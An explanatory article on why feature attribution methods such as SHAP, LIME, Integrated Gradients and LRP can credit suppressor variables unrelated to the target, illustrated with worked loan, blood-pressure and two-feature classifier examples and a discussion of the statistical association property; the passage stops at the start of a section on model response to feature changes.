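# Why feature attribution methods fail formal correctness properties, and whether optimising them helps

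## What is a feature attribution, and what could make one correct?

A feature attribution is a number that represents how important one input is to a machine-learning model, either overall or for a single prediction. Attribution methods, which compute these numbers, are among the most widely used tools in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to make models' decisions understandable to people. Doctors, lenders and engineers often interpret attributions as the reasons for a decision. Over the past decade or so, several research groups have defined properties that attributions must have for this interpretation to be justified, and have shown by proof and experiment that popular methods lack them.

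A small example fixes the terms. A bank wants to know in advance whether applicants will repay a loan. Repayment is the target, the real-world quantity that the bank wants to predict. The model takes two features, or input variables: income and existing debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars. From past loans the bank has fitted this formula:

f(income, debt) = 1 + 2 × income − 3 × debt

The result is the model's output. A higher output means repayment is more likely, and the bank refuses anyone who scores below 5. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and debts of $20,000 scores 1 + 8 − 6 = 3, so the bank turns her down. The average applicant, with an income of $50,000 and debts of $10,000, scores 8. The first applicant's score of 3 is the output of the formula, which is different from the target, whether she would actually have repaid.

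We can see each feature's role in a formula this short without an attribution method. But modern models perform so many operations that inspecting their parameters doesn't reveal these roles. People want to know them for at least three reasons.

One use of feature attributions is to find shortcuts, patterns that help a model on its training data but fail elsewhere. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) recall a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the outcome. A list of important features makes this leak easy to notice, though it is hard to see in the raw data. They also examined a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. Their method highlighted words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all in the atheism class.

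People also want to predict the effect of a change. The refused applicant wants to know whether a higher income would get her the loan. Researchers call this task algorithmic recourse.

People also want attributions so that they can justify a decision to the person it affects or to a professional who must act on it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a doctor who learns that a model predicted flu because of the patient's sneezing and headache, even though the absence of fatigue counted against it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) adds legal reasons, citing the "right to explanation" in European data protection law and the notices that US lenders must give to applicants they refuse.

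### How the methods compute their scores

The simplest method is the gradient. It scores each feature by the slope of the output, that is, by how fast the output rises when that feature alone rises by a tiny amount:

Gradientᵢ(x) = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

A slope describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, takes in more of the model by adding a baseline, a reference input x′ with which to compare the input x. For images the baseline is often a black picture. The method walks in a straight line from x′ to x, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has travelled:

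IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no slopes. It makes many altered copies z of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model g, usually a linear one, to the results. Copies close to the original count for more. The coefficients of g are the attributions, and LIME finds them by minimising

Σ π(x, z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π(x, z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

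Here D is a distance, σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. The vector z′ consists of on/off switches. Turning a switch off removes a word from a text or greys out a patch of an image.

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among the members of a team. The features are the team. Let v(S) be the expected output when the model knows only the features in the set S. SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much v changes when feature i arrives, and averages over all possible orders of arrival. With d features in total, this gives

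φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S without i

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes a neural network's output backwards, layer by layer, to the input. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, and the total stays the same at every layer.

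The gradient and Integrated Gradients are gradient-based methods, while LIME and SHAP are perturbation-based, meaning they alter or remove features and record how the output changes. The two families are closely related in some cases. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved that a version of LIME for continuous features converges to the average gradient around the input as the number of altered copies of that input grows.

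### The same applicant, several answers

In the loan model, the slopes are the weights, so the gradient is +2 for income and −3 for debt for every applicant. The LIME variant that Agarwal and colleagues study also returns the weights, because the best linear fit to a linear model is the model itself.

The slope is constant along the path that Integrated Gradients uses, so the formula simplifies to wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), the weight times the difference from the baseline. With a baseline of zero income and zero debt, income gets 2 × 4 = +8 and debt gets −3 × 2 = −6. With the average applicant as the baseline, income gets 2 × (4 − 5) = −2 and debt gets −3 × (2 − 1) = −3.

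SHAP needs four values of v. The expected output is 8 with nothing known, 1 + 8 − 3 = 6 with only income known, 1 + 10 − 6 = 5 with only debt known, and 3 with both known. Adding income therefore changes the expected output by 6 − 8 = −2 if it comes first and by 3 − 5 = −2 if it comes second. Income's attribution is the average of these, −2, and the same steps give −3 for debt. Lundberg and Lee state that, in general, a feature's attribution in a linear model is wᵢ times the difference between its value and its average.

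| Method | Income | Debt | What the score is on a linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +2 | −3 | weight |
| LIME, sampling values around the applicant | +2 | −3 | weight |
| LIME, with switches that reset a feature to its average | −2 | −3 | weight × distance from average |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | +8 | −6 | weight × value |
| Integrated Gradients, average baseline | −2 | −3 | weight × distance from average |
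| SHAP | −2 | −3 | weight × distance from average |
| LRP, constant split equally between the features | +8.5 | −5.5 | weight × value, plus a share of the constant |

All these rows are arithmetically correct, but income counts in the applicant's favour in some and against her in others because they use different comparisons. An income of $40,000 is much better than none but worse than average. The choice of comparison can also be arbitrary in a way that no user would notice. Chen, Covert and colleagues give an example of a linear model in which gender is one feature and the baseline is all zeros. If the programmer codes male as 0, a man's gender receives an attribution of 0. If the programmer codes male as 1 and adjusts the formula so that every prediction stays the same, it receives −10.

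The formulas also all leave out the target. Each method takes the model and an input, and most take a baseline as well. Whether past borrowers repaid affects the scores only through the weights learned in training. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses more than ten methods on a two-feature classifier, and there too, many of the scores are transformed versions of the weights. If a weight is a poor guide to how a feature relates to the target, scores derived from it have the same problem.

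SHAP has two forms, which differ in how they fill in the absent features. Marginal SHAP, the form in the table, draws their values from the data without regard to the values of the present features, so the model may have to score combinations that no real applicant has. Conditional SHAP draws them only from cases that match the present values, so a feature can get credit for the information it carries about the others.

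Suppose the bank drops debt from its formula, leaving 1 + 2 × income, while its files also hold a tax bill that rises in exact step with income. The applicant now scores 2 points below average. Marginal SHAP gives income −2 and the tax bill 0, because the model doesn't use the tax bill. Conditional SHAP gives −1 to each, because either figure alone is enough to work out the output. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional form and proposed the marginal form as an approximation, because conditional distributions are hard to estimate, but the two can differ considerably when features are correlated. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from US health survey data on 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index no importance, while conditional SHAP gave it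 clear importance because it was correlated with features the model did use.

### Axioms, faithfulness metrics and correctness

Because there are so many answers, researchers have looked for reasons to prefer one. Axioms, faithfulness metrics, and correctness for a stated purpose are three different kinds of reason that are easy to confuse.

Axioms are rules that a method must obey on every model. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the output at the input and the average output at the baseline. In the loan example, −2 and −3 add up to 3 − 8 = −5. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines linearity for models that are sums of functions of single features. It requires each feature's attribution to depend only on that feature's function. (Sundararajan and colleagues use the word for a related rule,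 which requires the attributions for a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of their attributions.) Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP obey both completeness and linearity.

Sensitivity has two parts. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ too, that feature must receive a non-zero score. A feature the function does not depend on must receive zero, a rule that conditional SHAP broke in the tax bill example. The gradient breaks the first part. Sundararajan and colleagues take a model with one feature, x, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives x a score of zero, even though changing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second, so Integrated Gradients multiplies the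 average slope, ½, by the change in x, 2, and returns 1.

Axioms rule out some odd behaviour, but they do not single out one answer. Sundararajan and colleagues show this themselves with the function min(x₁, x₂), the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zeros. The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients credits all of it to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each feature ½, and both answers are complete. A single method can also give different answers depending on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) applies Integrated Gradients to the product x₁ × x₂ at the point (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), the method splits the credit evenly, but from (1, 0) it gives everything to x₂. Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP is the only additive method with three desirable properties, but their proof assumes a given way of removing features, and marginal and conditional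 SHAP remove them differently.

A faithfulness metric tests attributions by experimenting on the model. The best-known version, pixel flipping, scrambles or blanks the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the model's output or accuracy falls. A large fall counts in favour of the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that a scrambled image is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall for that reason alone. They turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would show whether a bad result came from the attribution method, the model or the test itself.

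The metric's ranking also depends on the baseline, as the loan model shows. Resetting the applicant's income to the average moves the model's output by 2 points, and resetting her debt moves it by 3, so the metric ranks debt first. Resetting her income to zero moves the output by 8 points, and resetting her debt to zero moves it by 6, so the metric ranks income first. Apart from the sign, these are the scores that Integrated Gradients gives with the same baseline, so each version of the method gets a perfect score when the test uses its baseline. Wilming and colleagues remark more generally that such metrics, because they are defined by a procedure, can themselves count as attribution methods.

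Whether attribution scores are correct depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw from them. Chen, Janizek and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks. They first trained a model of loan default on data from a lending site and let each simulated applicant reset features to their average values, most important first. Following marginal SHAP's ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster than following conditional SHAP's. This is expected, because on a linear score a feature's marginal SHAP value is the change that such a reset produces, but it confirms that the method fits the purpose. They then tested whether the rankings could reveal something about the world rather than the model. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and conditional SHAP's ranking was better at recovering the 40.

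Researchers who propose attribution methods seldom say which kind of conclusion they have in mind. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) complain that Ribeiro and colleagues never define which features LIME should highlight, so the algorithm serves as its own definition of importance. LIME's output is then correct by definition, so no conclusion follows from its being correct.

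### Necessary properties

There is no agreed definition of a correct explanation, but we can still call an attribution incorrect if it lacks a necessary property. A necessary property is a condition that attributions must meet for a given conclusion to follow from them, though meeting it may not be enough. Similarly, we don't need a theory of heat to reject a thermometer that gives the same reading in ice water and in boiling water.

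When a radiologist sees a high score on a patch of tissue and concludes that the patch carries information about cancer, she assumes that the method gives high scores only to features that carry such information. Haufe and colleagues call this the statistical association property and describe it as "necessary, though not sufficient". It is not sufficient because a method that scored every feature zero would have the property but be useless. If a method lacks the property, though, the score alone does not support the radiologist's conclusion.

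Bilodeau and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the effects of changing a feature. Anyone advising the refused applicant must at least be able to tell whether the model's output rises or falls with income. They prove that, for rich enough classes of models, no complete and linear method can guarantee a better answer to this than random guessing.

How much a violation matters is open to dispute. A counterexample rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often the inference goes wrong on the models people train. A defender of SHAP can also argue that the −2 for income is a true statement about the bank's formula, and that anyone who reads it as a statement about repayment is misusing it. Haufe and colleagues partly agree, accepting that a developer who only wants to find and remove unused inputs doesn't need to consider the target. But they reply that most uses of attributions,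 from checking a model against medical knowledge to finding treatments, do involve the world behind the data. The defence also doesn't answer Bilodeau and colleagues, whose questions are only about the model.

### Three senses of "optimising"

Someone whose method fails such a test will naturally try to improve it, and "optimising" can mean three different repairs.

The most modest form of optimisation is choosing a method's settings, such as the baseline in Integrated Gradients, the width σ in LIME, or the number of altered copies. These can matter a great deal, as when changing the baseline moved income's attribution from +8 to −2. Haufe and colleagues note that authors often neither justify nor document such choices.

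A more ambitious fix is to optimise the scores themselves, by searching for the attributions that do best on some objective, such as a faithfulness metric. LIME already does a little of this when it minimises its fitting error, and the loan model shows a limit of this approach. LIME's scores of +2 and −3 reproduce the model exactly, so the fitting error is zero and can't be reduced further. If those scores mislead someone about repayment, the problem is with the objective.

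The remaining option is to redesign the method to compute something else, usually from additional information. For example, the Pattern approach, which Haufe and colleagues developed for linear models, replaces each weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's output. This covariance depends on how the features vary together in the data as well as on the model's formula.

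## Why do attribution methods credit features that say nothing about the target?

The radiologist's conclusion about the patch of tissue depends on the statistical association property (SAP). As Haufe and colleagues define it, a method has the SAP if every statistically significant non-zero attribution indicates that the feature is associated with the target:

eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent

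Here eⱼ is the attribution of feature xⱼ, and y is the target. Two variables are independent if learning the value of one never changes the probabilities for the other. The definition includes "significant" because scores estimated from limited data are rarely exactly zero. The arrow points in only one direction, so a method must not credit a feature that is independent of the target, but it may give zero to a feature that is associated with the target, since a model need not use every such feature.

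The property comes from brain imaging research. In 2014, Haufe and colleagues showed in *NeuroImage* that a linear model can put large weights on measurements unrelated to what it predicts. A researcher who interprets the weights may then link a brain region to an unrelated disease. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) turned this observation into a formal criterion in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They distinguish features that influence a model's output from features that are associated with the target. In a linear model, the first group is the features with non-zero weights, while membership in the second depends only on the data. They argue that an attribution method should highlight only features associated with the target.

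A feature can influence the output without being associated with the target if it helps the model cancel noise in another feature. Researchers have discussed such features since the 1940s and call them suppressor variables. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model must use age to judge whether a reading is unusual.

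Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose that a healthy person's blood pressure is 100 plus half their age, and that the disease adds 20. A reading of 135 is then normal at 70 but a sign of disease at 30. A model can tell the two patients apart by computing

excess = blood pressure − 0.5 × age − 100

which is 0 for healthy people and 20 for sick people of any age. Age now has a weight of −0.5, although the disease is equally common at every age. If the average patient is 50, marginal SHAP gives a 70-year-old's age an attribution of −0.5 × (70 − 50) = −10. The patient could easily conclude that old age protects against the disease.

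Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a similar case in which a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Measured glucose is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Ignoring the noise, a healthy person would have a reading of 129 after eating 110 units of carbohydrate, and a diabetic would have the same reading after eating 10. A large breakfast therefore makes diabetes a less likely explanation for a high reading. Shapley values are negative for large breakfasts, as if a single carbohydrate-rich meal reduced the risk of diabetes.

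### A classifier with one informative feature

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues study suppression in a problem small enough to solve exactly. The target y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and there are two features:

x₁ = y + η₁
x₂ = η₂

The terms η₁ and η₂ are normally distributed noise with mean zero, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. More compactly, x = (1, 0)z + η, with y = z. Only x₁ contains the target. The other feature, x₂, is just noise and is independent of y, so on its own it predicts y no better than chance.

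If c is not zero, though, x₂ carries information about the noise in x₁. The best estimate of η₁ from η₂ is (c·s₁/s₂) × η₂, and the best classifier subtracts this estimate from x₁. This fixes the ratio of the two weights:

w₂ / w₁ = −c·s₁/s₂

Scaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1 gives w₁ = α and w₂ = −α·c·s₁/s₂, where α = 1/√(1 + (c·s₁/s₂)²). The classifier computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts +1 if the result is positive.

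With noise variances of 0.8 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂ and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is −1.01 and the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71. The uninformative feature x₂ therefore gets about as much weight as the informative x₁. This weight improves the predictions because subtracting the scaled x₂ reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.288. Accuracy rises from about 87% with x₁ alone to about 97% with both features.

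The suppressor, x₂, can also get a larger weight than x₁. With a correlation of −0.8 and variances of 1 and 0.15, the weights are 0.44 for x₁ and 0.90 for x₂. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues use this case to show that people can't avoid suppressors by looking only at the highest-ranked features.

### What each method gives the suppressor

We can compare the methods on one case, using the earlier weights of 0.70 and −0.71. If the true class is −1 and the noise terms are 1.2 and 1.0, then x₁ = −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 and x₂ = 1.0. Someone who saw only x₁ would guess +1, because it is positive. The classifier computes 0.70 × 0.2 − 0.71 × 1.0 = −0.57 and correctly predicts −1.

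| Method | x₁ (informative) | x₂ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +0.70 | −0.71 |
| LIME (up to a common factor) | +0.70 | −0.71 |
| Partial dependence plot, slope | +0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | +0.14 | −0.71 |
| LRP | +0.14 | −0.71 |
| Marginal SHAP | +0.14 | −0.71 |
| Conditional SHAP | −0.20 | −0.37 |
| Permutation importance, rise in squared error | 1.91 | 0.51 |
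| Counterfactual, change required | +0.40 | −0.41 |

The methods in the first three rows all return the weights, as the gradient and one form of LIME did for the loan model. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues cite a proof that on a linear model LIME's coefficients are approximately proportional to the gradient. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output as one feature varies and the others keep their usual distribution. For x₂, the plot is a straight line sloping downwards, although the target doesn't vary with x₂.

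Integrated Gradients, LRP and marginal SHAP again multiply each weight by the feature's distance from a reference value. Both features average zero here, so with a baseline of zeros the three methods agree. They give the suppressor −0.71 × 1.0 = −0.71 and x₁ only 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14, a fifth as much. (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues print squared terms in their formula for Integrated Gradients, which is a slip, but the suppressor's score is non-zero with the correct formula too.)

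Conditional SHAP takes the correlation between the features into account, but it still credits the suppressor, x₂, because x₂ is informative about the model's output once x₁ is known. The calculation uses four expected outputs. With nothing known, the expected output is 0. With only x₁ known, it is 0.16. With only x₂ known, the expected value of x₁ is 1.01 × 1.0, so the expected output is 0.70 × 1.01 − 0.71 × 1.0, which is 0. With both known, it is −0.57. Adding x₂ first therefore changes nothing, but adding it after x₁ changes the expected output by −0.57 − 0.16 = −0.73. Conditional SHAP averages the two changes and gives x₂ an attribution of −0.37.

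Permutation importance scores a feature for the model as a whole by shuffling its values among the cases and measuring how much the error rises. Shuffling x₂ raises the classifier's mean squared error from 0.23 to 0.74. The classifier still subtracts 1.01 times x₂ from x₁, but the shuffled values no longer match the noise in x₁, so the subtraction adds noise instead of removing it. Accuracy falls to about 81%, lower than with x₁ alone. Faithfulness metrics that delete features favour suppressors for much the same reason.

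A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision. For this classifier, the nearest point on the decision boundary is x − f(x)·w, or about (0.60, 0.59), so the recommended change is to raise x₁ by 0.40 and lower x₂ by 0.41. Neither change would affect the target, because here the target influences x₁, not the other way round. Haufe and colleagues warn that it would be "irresponsible" to apply such recommendations to the real-world target.

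If the noise terms are uncorrelated, the best classifier ignores x₂, so all these scores for x₂ are zero. Haufe and colleagues conclude that the main technical problem is the assumption, sometimes explicit and sometimes hidden, that the features are independent of one another. They point out that the same weights would mean something completely different if the features were independent.

In a second dataset, the noise terms have the same variances as before but are uncorrelated, and x₂ carries information about the target: x₂ = −0.63y + η₂. A low x₂ is now evidence for +1, and the best classifier again has weights of 0.70 and −0.71. Because the features also still average zero, the gradient, LIME, LRP, Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP give the input (0.2, 1.0) exactly the same scores in both datasets, although x₂ is independent of the target in the first and informative in the second.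 The same is true of any method that uses only the formula, the input and the feature averages. Such a method could have the SAP only by giving x₂ a score of zero in both datasets, which would mean ignoring an informative feature in the second.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues also found measures that give the suppressor exactly zero. A marginal plot, or M-plot, shows the average output among real cases that share a value of x₂. The plot is flat because this average is always 0, just as the expected output in the SHAP calculation was 0 when only x₂ was known. The feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) is the standard deviation of this curve, so it is also zero. The suppressor also scores zero under the Pattern approach. These measures account for correlations in the data, as conditional SHAP does, but they never measure what x₂ adds once x₁ is known.

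One of the favourable results depends on how the analyst computes R², the share of the target's variance that a model explains. A version of the Shapley value divides R² among the features. If the analyst computes R² for every set of features from the weights of the full classifier, the suppressor gets zero. If the analyst instead trains a separate linear regression on each set, as the method's inventors intended, adding x₂ to x₁ raises R² from 0.56 to 0.78, and the suppressor gets half of the gain, 0.11. Martin and Haufe remark that the zero holds only for this example and this approximation.

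### Simple models have the same problem

Models simple enough to understand directly, which some researchers recommend using instead of attribution methods, can still mislead people about which features are informative about the target. The two-feature classifier is about as simple as a model can be, yet anyone who judged x₂ by its weight would wrongly conclude that it is informative. Training the classifier again would not fix this, because the best linear classifier for this problem is unique up to scale and gives x₂ a nonzero weight.

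*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an even simpler example. Let x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d is a disturbance. The formula x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. Its weights of 1 and −1 suggest that the two features contribute equally, although x₂ contains only the disturbance.

Generalised additive models (GAMs) are a popular compromise between linear models and more flexible ones. A GAM has the form

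g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p)

where each fⱼ is a curve learned from the data, β₀ is a constant, and g is a fixed function that adapts the formula to the type of target. As *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes, linear models are the special case in which the curves are straight lines. The attraction is that an analyst can plot each curve and read off what the model does with each feature.

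But *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) shows that a feature's curve may not be flat even when the feature has no association with the target. In the blood pressure example, the curve for age falls by half a point per year, although the true rate of disease is the same at every age. Clark and colleagues also examined a GAM that predicts mortality from MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records. They found that the model uses one feature that isn't informative about mortality and doesn't use another that predicts mortality on its own, so a doctor could misjudge both features from their curves.

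Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that models with few features have an advantage, because an analyst has fewer weights or curves to interpret. But a small model may still need a suppressor to reach its best accuracy. GAMs also have a weakness unrelated to suppressors. When features are correlated, different sets of curves can fit the data about equally well, so the plots may depend on arbitrary details of the fitting. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) discuss several forms of this ambiguity in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* and urge restraint in calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use.

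### Explaining the model or the data

Many people would say that the scores in the table are correct. The classifier multiplies x₂ by −0.71, and its accuracy depends on this step. A method that gave x₂ a score of zero would therefore leave out part of the reason the model produced a particular output.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues give the best-known defence of this view. They call the attributions that suited their loan experiment "true to the model" and those that suited their search for genes "true to the data". Both are useful, but they consider the first kind best for most applications of explainable AI, because the goal is usually to explain the model itself.

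The two-feature classifier gives good reasons to take the objection seriously. Anyone who can edit the model's input can change its decision in the example by lowering x₂ from 1.0 to just below 0.2 and leaving x₁ alone. An M-plot or FIRM would not reveal this. If the sensor that records x₂ broke and returned random values with the usual spread, accuracy would fall from 97% to 81%, as it does when the feature is shuffled. An engineer responsible for the system needs to know that it depends on this sensor, and permutation importance shows that it does.

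*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two kinds of SHAP as a source of controversy. That dispute differs from the one about the SAP. Conditional SHAP is supposed to be true to the data, yet it gives the suppressor −0.37. The gene experiment that Chen, Janizek and colleagues offer in its favour doesn't test this weakness. None of the genes contained any of the noise that the researchers added to the drug response, so no gene could help a model by cancelling it.

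Defenders of the SAP reply in part that "the model uses this feature" is less clear than it sounds. In the example of Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, the output x₁ − x₂ always equals the signal s. If the disturbance d rises by 1 in the real world, both features rise by 1 and the output stays the same. The model includes x₂ so that its output will not depend on the disturbance. Editing x₂ alone does change the output, but in this example the edited input would misrepresent the world, because the two features share the same disturbance. Wilming, Budding and colleagues argue more generally that understanding a model's behaviour in its intended use requires considering the distribution of its data. That is fair for a model that receives only ordinary inputs, but it doesn't cover the broken sensor or a person who edits one entry on a form.

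The more important reply, from Haufe and colleagues, is that nearly everything people hope to do with attributions presupposes the SAP. They go through the main uses one by one, and their argument is more convincing for some than for others.

The objection to crediting features unrelated to the target is most convincing for scientific discovery and for choosing treatments, because these uses depend on how a feature relates to the target, not on whether the model uses it. A biologist who runs an experiment because a model gives a gene a high attribution expects the gene to have something to do with the disease. If the gene is a suppressor, which the model uses only to correct another measurement, the experiment is likely to be a waste of time. A hospital looking for ways to reduce mortality likewise gains nothing from changing a suppressor.

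The argument also applies when an expert uses attributions to judge a model. Wilming, Budding and colleagues describe a doctor who may reject a model as untrustworthy because it gives weight to a variable known to be unrelated to the disease, even though the model is using that variable sensibly. Haufe and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which the expert trusts the explanation and concludes that the suppressor is informative. A method that repeatedly highlights the same suppressor can strengthen this false belief. An expert who understood the role of age in the blood pressure model could avoid both mistakes, but the attribution doesn't reveal that role.

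A similar difficulty arises when developers use attributions to look for shortcuts. A watermark that happens to appear mostly on images of one class is associated with the target in the training data, and a model that relies on it may fail on other data. Varying light can instead be a suppressor that the model corrects for. Attribution methods may highlight both, so the developer needs other evidence to tell which is a problem.

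Protected characteristics such as sex are a harder case. Wilming, Budding and colleagues imagine a blood marker whose normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, and a clinician who sees that sex influenced the result might wrongly infer that sex is a risk factor. Haufe and colleagues extend the point to hiring, where a non-zero weight on sex could mean that the model exploits a link between sex and job performance, or that it removes an irrelevant difference from some other measurement. Their argument holds for a regulator who wants to know which of these is happening. But a rule might forbid an employer from giving different scores to two candidates who differ only in their recorded sex. The model would break that rule in both cases, and an attribution that gave sex a score of zero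 would hide the violation.

The remaining uses concern the model alone. A developer who wants to remove unused inputs, an engineer who wants to know which sensors the system depends on, and an applicant who only wants a different output from the bank's formula don't need the SAP. For the engineer and the applicant, a method that has the SAP may even be unsuitable. So the SAP is necessary for conclusions about the target, but the argument of Haufe and colleagues goes too far if applied to every diagnosis of a model. This objection doesn't justify the common practice of computing scores that describe the model and then drawing conclusions about the world from them.

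The SAP is a weak requirement even where it is the right one. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly independent of the target, and they say it is unclear what score a nearly independent feature should receive. Suppose x₂ contains a tenth of the signal, so x₂ = 0.1y + η₂. The best weights are now about 0.73 and −0.69, hardly different from before. Because x₂ is associated with the target, the SAP no longer rules out a large attribution to it. Yet a high x₂ is weak evidence that y is +1, while its negative weight moves the prediction strongly towards −1.

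Clark and colleagues found a feature of this type in the MIMIC-IV data and call it a negative suppressor. The feature is somewhat informative about mortality, but the model uses it in the opposite direction. Martin and Haufe produce the same effect in simulated data on diabetes, where a high body mass index is associated with higher risk. Conventional Shapley values are negative for high values of the index, because the calculation also considers the index alongside blood glucose and average blood sugar. A careless reader would conclude that being overweight protects against diabetes, and checking the SAP would not reveal the error.

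It is also unclear how often suppressors cause trouble in practice. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors occur widely in real datasets, and measurements with shifting baselines or varying backgrounds are common. Wilming, Budding and colleagues more cautiously say that the effect on real explanations is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields. Much of the work on the SAP comes from Haufe and a group of co-authors, but the derivations for the two-feature problem are short enough for readers to check.

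### Features that are informative only together

The SAP considers each feature on its own, which creates a difficulty when features are informative only in combination. The standard example is "exclusive or", or XOR. Let x₁ and x₂ be two independent fair coin flips, coded as −1 and +1, and let the target be their product:

y = x₁ × x₂

The target is +1 when the coins match and −1 when they don't. Learning either x₁ or x₂ alone leaves the chance of a match at 50%, so each feature is independent of the target, even though the two together determine it.

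Under the SAP, both features must get zero. If a model computes the product exactly and the input is (1, 1), its output is 1, compared with an average of 0. SHAP gives each feature ½, which most people would consider correct. Scores of zero would violate completeness, since they don't add up to the difference of 1, and would give no importance to the only two features that matter.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues partly anticipated the problem. They acknowledge that in some image tasks the information may lie entirely in dependencies between pixels, and leave a better definition for such cases to future work. They also mention that a real relationship between a feature and the target can cancel out and leave no statistical association, but consider such situations "rather irrelevant in practice".

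This has some merit, because effects cancel exactly only when the values are exactly balanced. If x₁ is +1 in 60% of cases, the target agrees with x₂ 60% of the time, so x₂ is no longer independent of the target. But x₁ is still independent of the target as long as x₂ is equally likely to be +1 or −1. One hope that Haufe and colleagues describe for explainable AI is discovering diseases that depend on complex interactions between genes. A criterion that can exclude a gene because it acts only through an interaction is poorly suited to that task.

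Martin and Haufe accept that measuring importance one feature at a time is not enough, using the product of two features as an example. (Their argument needs the features coded as −1 and +1, which makes the product an "exclusive or", but they code them as 0 and 1, which makes it an "and".) They replace statistical association with a condition on the causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. A feature must get zero if no open path connects it to the target. A path is closed if two of its arrows point into the same variable, as when a disease and age both affect blood pressure.

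This condition separates the two cases. In the XOR problem, arrows run from both features directly to the target, so both may receive credit, and Martin and Haufe's method gives each of them ½ at (1, 1). In the blood pressure problem, the only path between age and the disease runs through blood pressure, where the arrows meet, so age gets zero. Martin and Haufe present this condition as a version of the SAP, and the two coincide whenever every open path in the graph produces a statistical association. That assumption fails for XOR, where their method credits features that are independent of the target, which the original SAP forbids. They have in effect replaced the SAP with a causal criterion that better fits what people mean by an informative feature.

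Applying the causal condition requires knowing the causal graph, which data alone may not reveal. Suppose y is a secret one-bit message, again coded as −1 or +1. The sender draws a random key x₂ and transmits x₁ = y × x₂, and the receiver uses the key to recover the message by computing x₁ × x₂. Each combination of values is exactly as frequent as in the coin example, so no statistical test can distinguish the two. But the arrows now run from the message and the key to the transmission, and the key is a suppressor. The causal condition gives it zero, while the same feature gets ½ in the coin example.

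## Can an attribution tell us how the model reacts when a feature changes?

The refused loan applicant wants to know whether the bank's model would score her higher if she earned $45,000 instead of $40,000. The answer depends only on the model, so she doesn't need a causal graph, and it makes no difference here whether a method has the SAP. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues about random guessing shows why Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP may not help her, even though they are supposed to describe the model.

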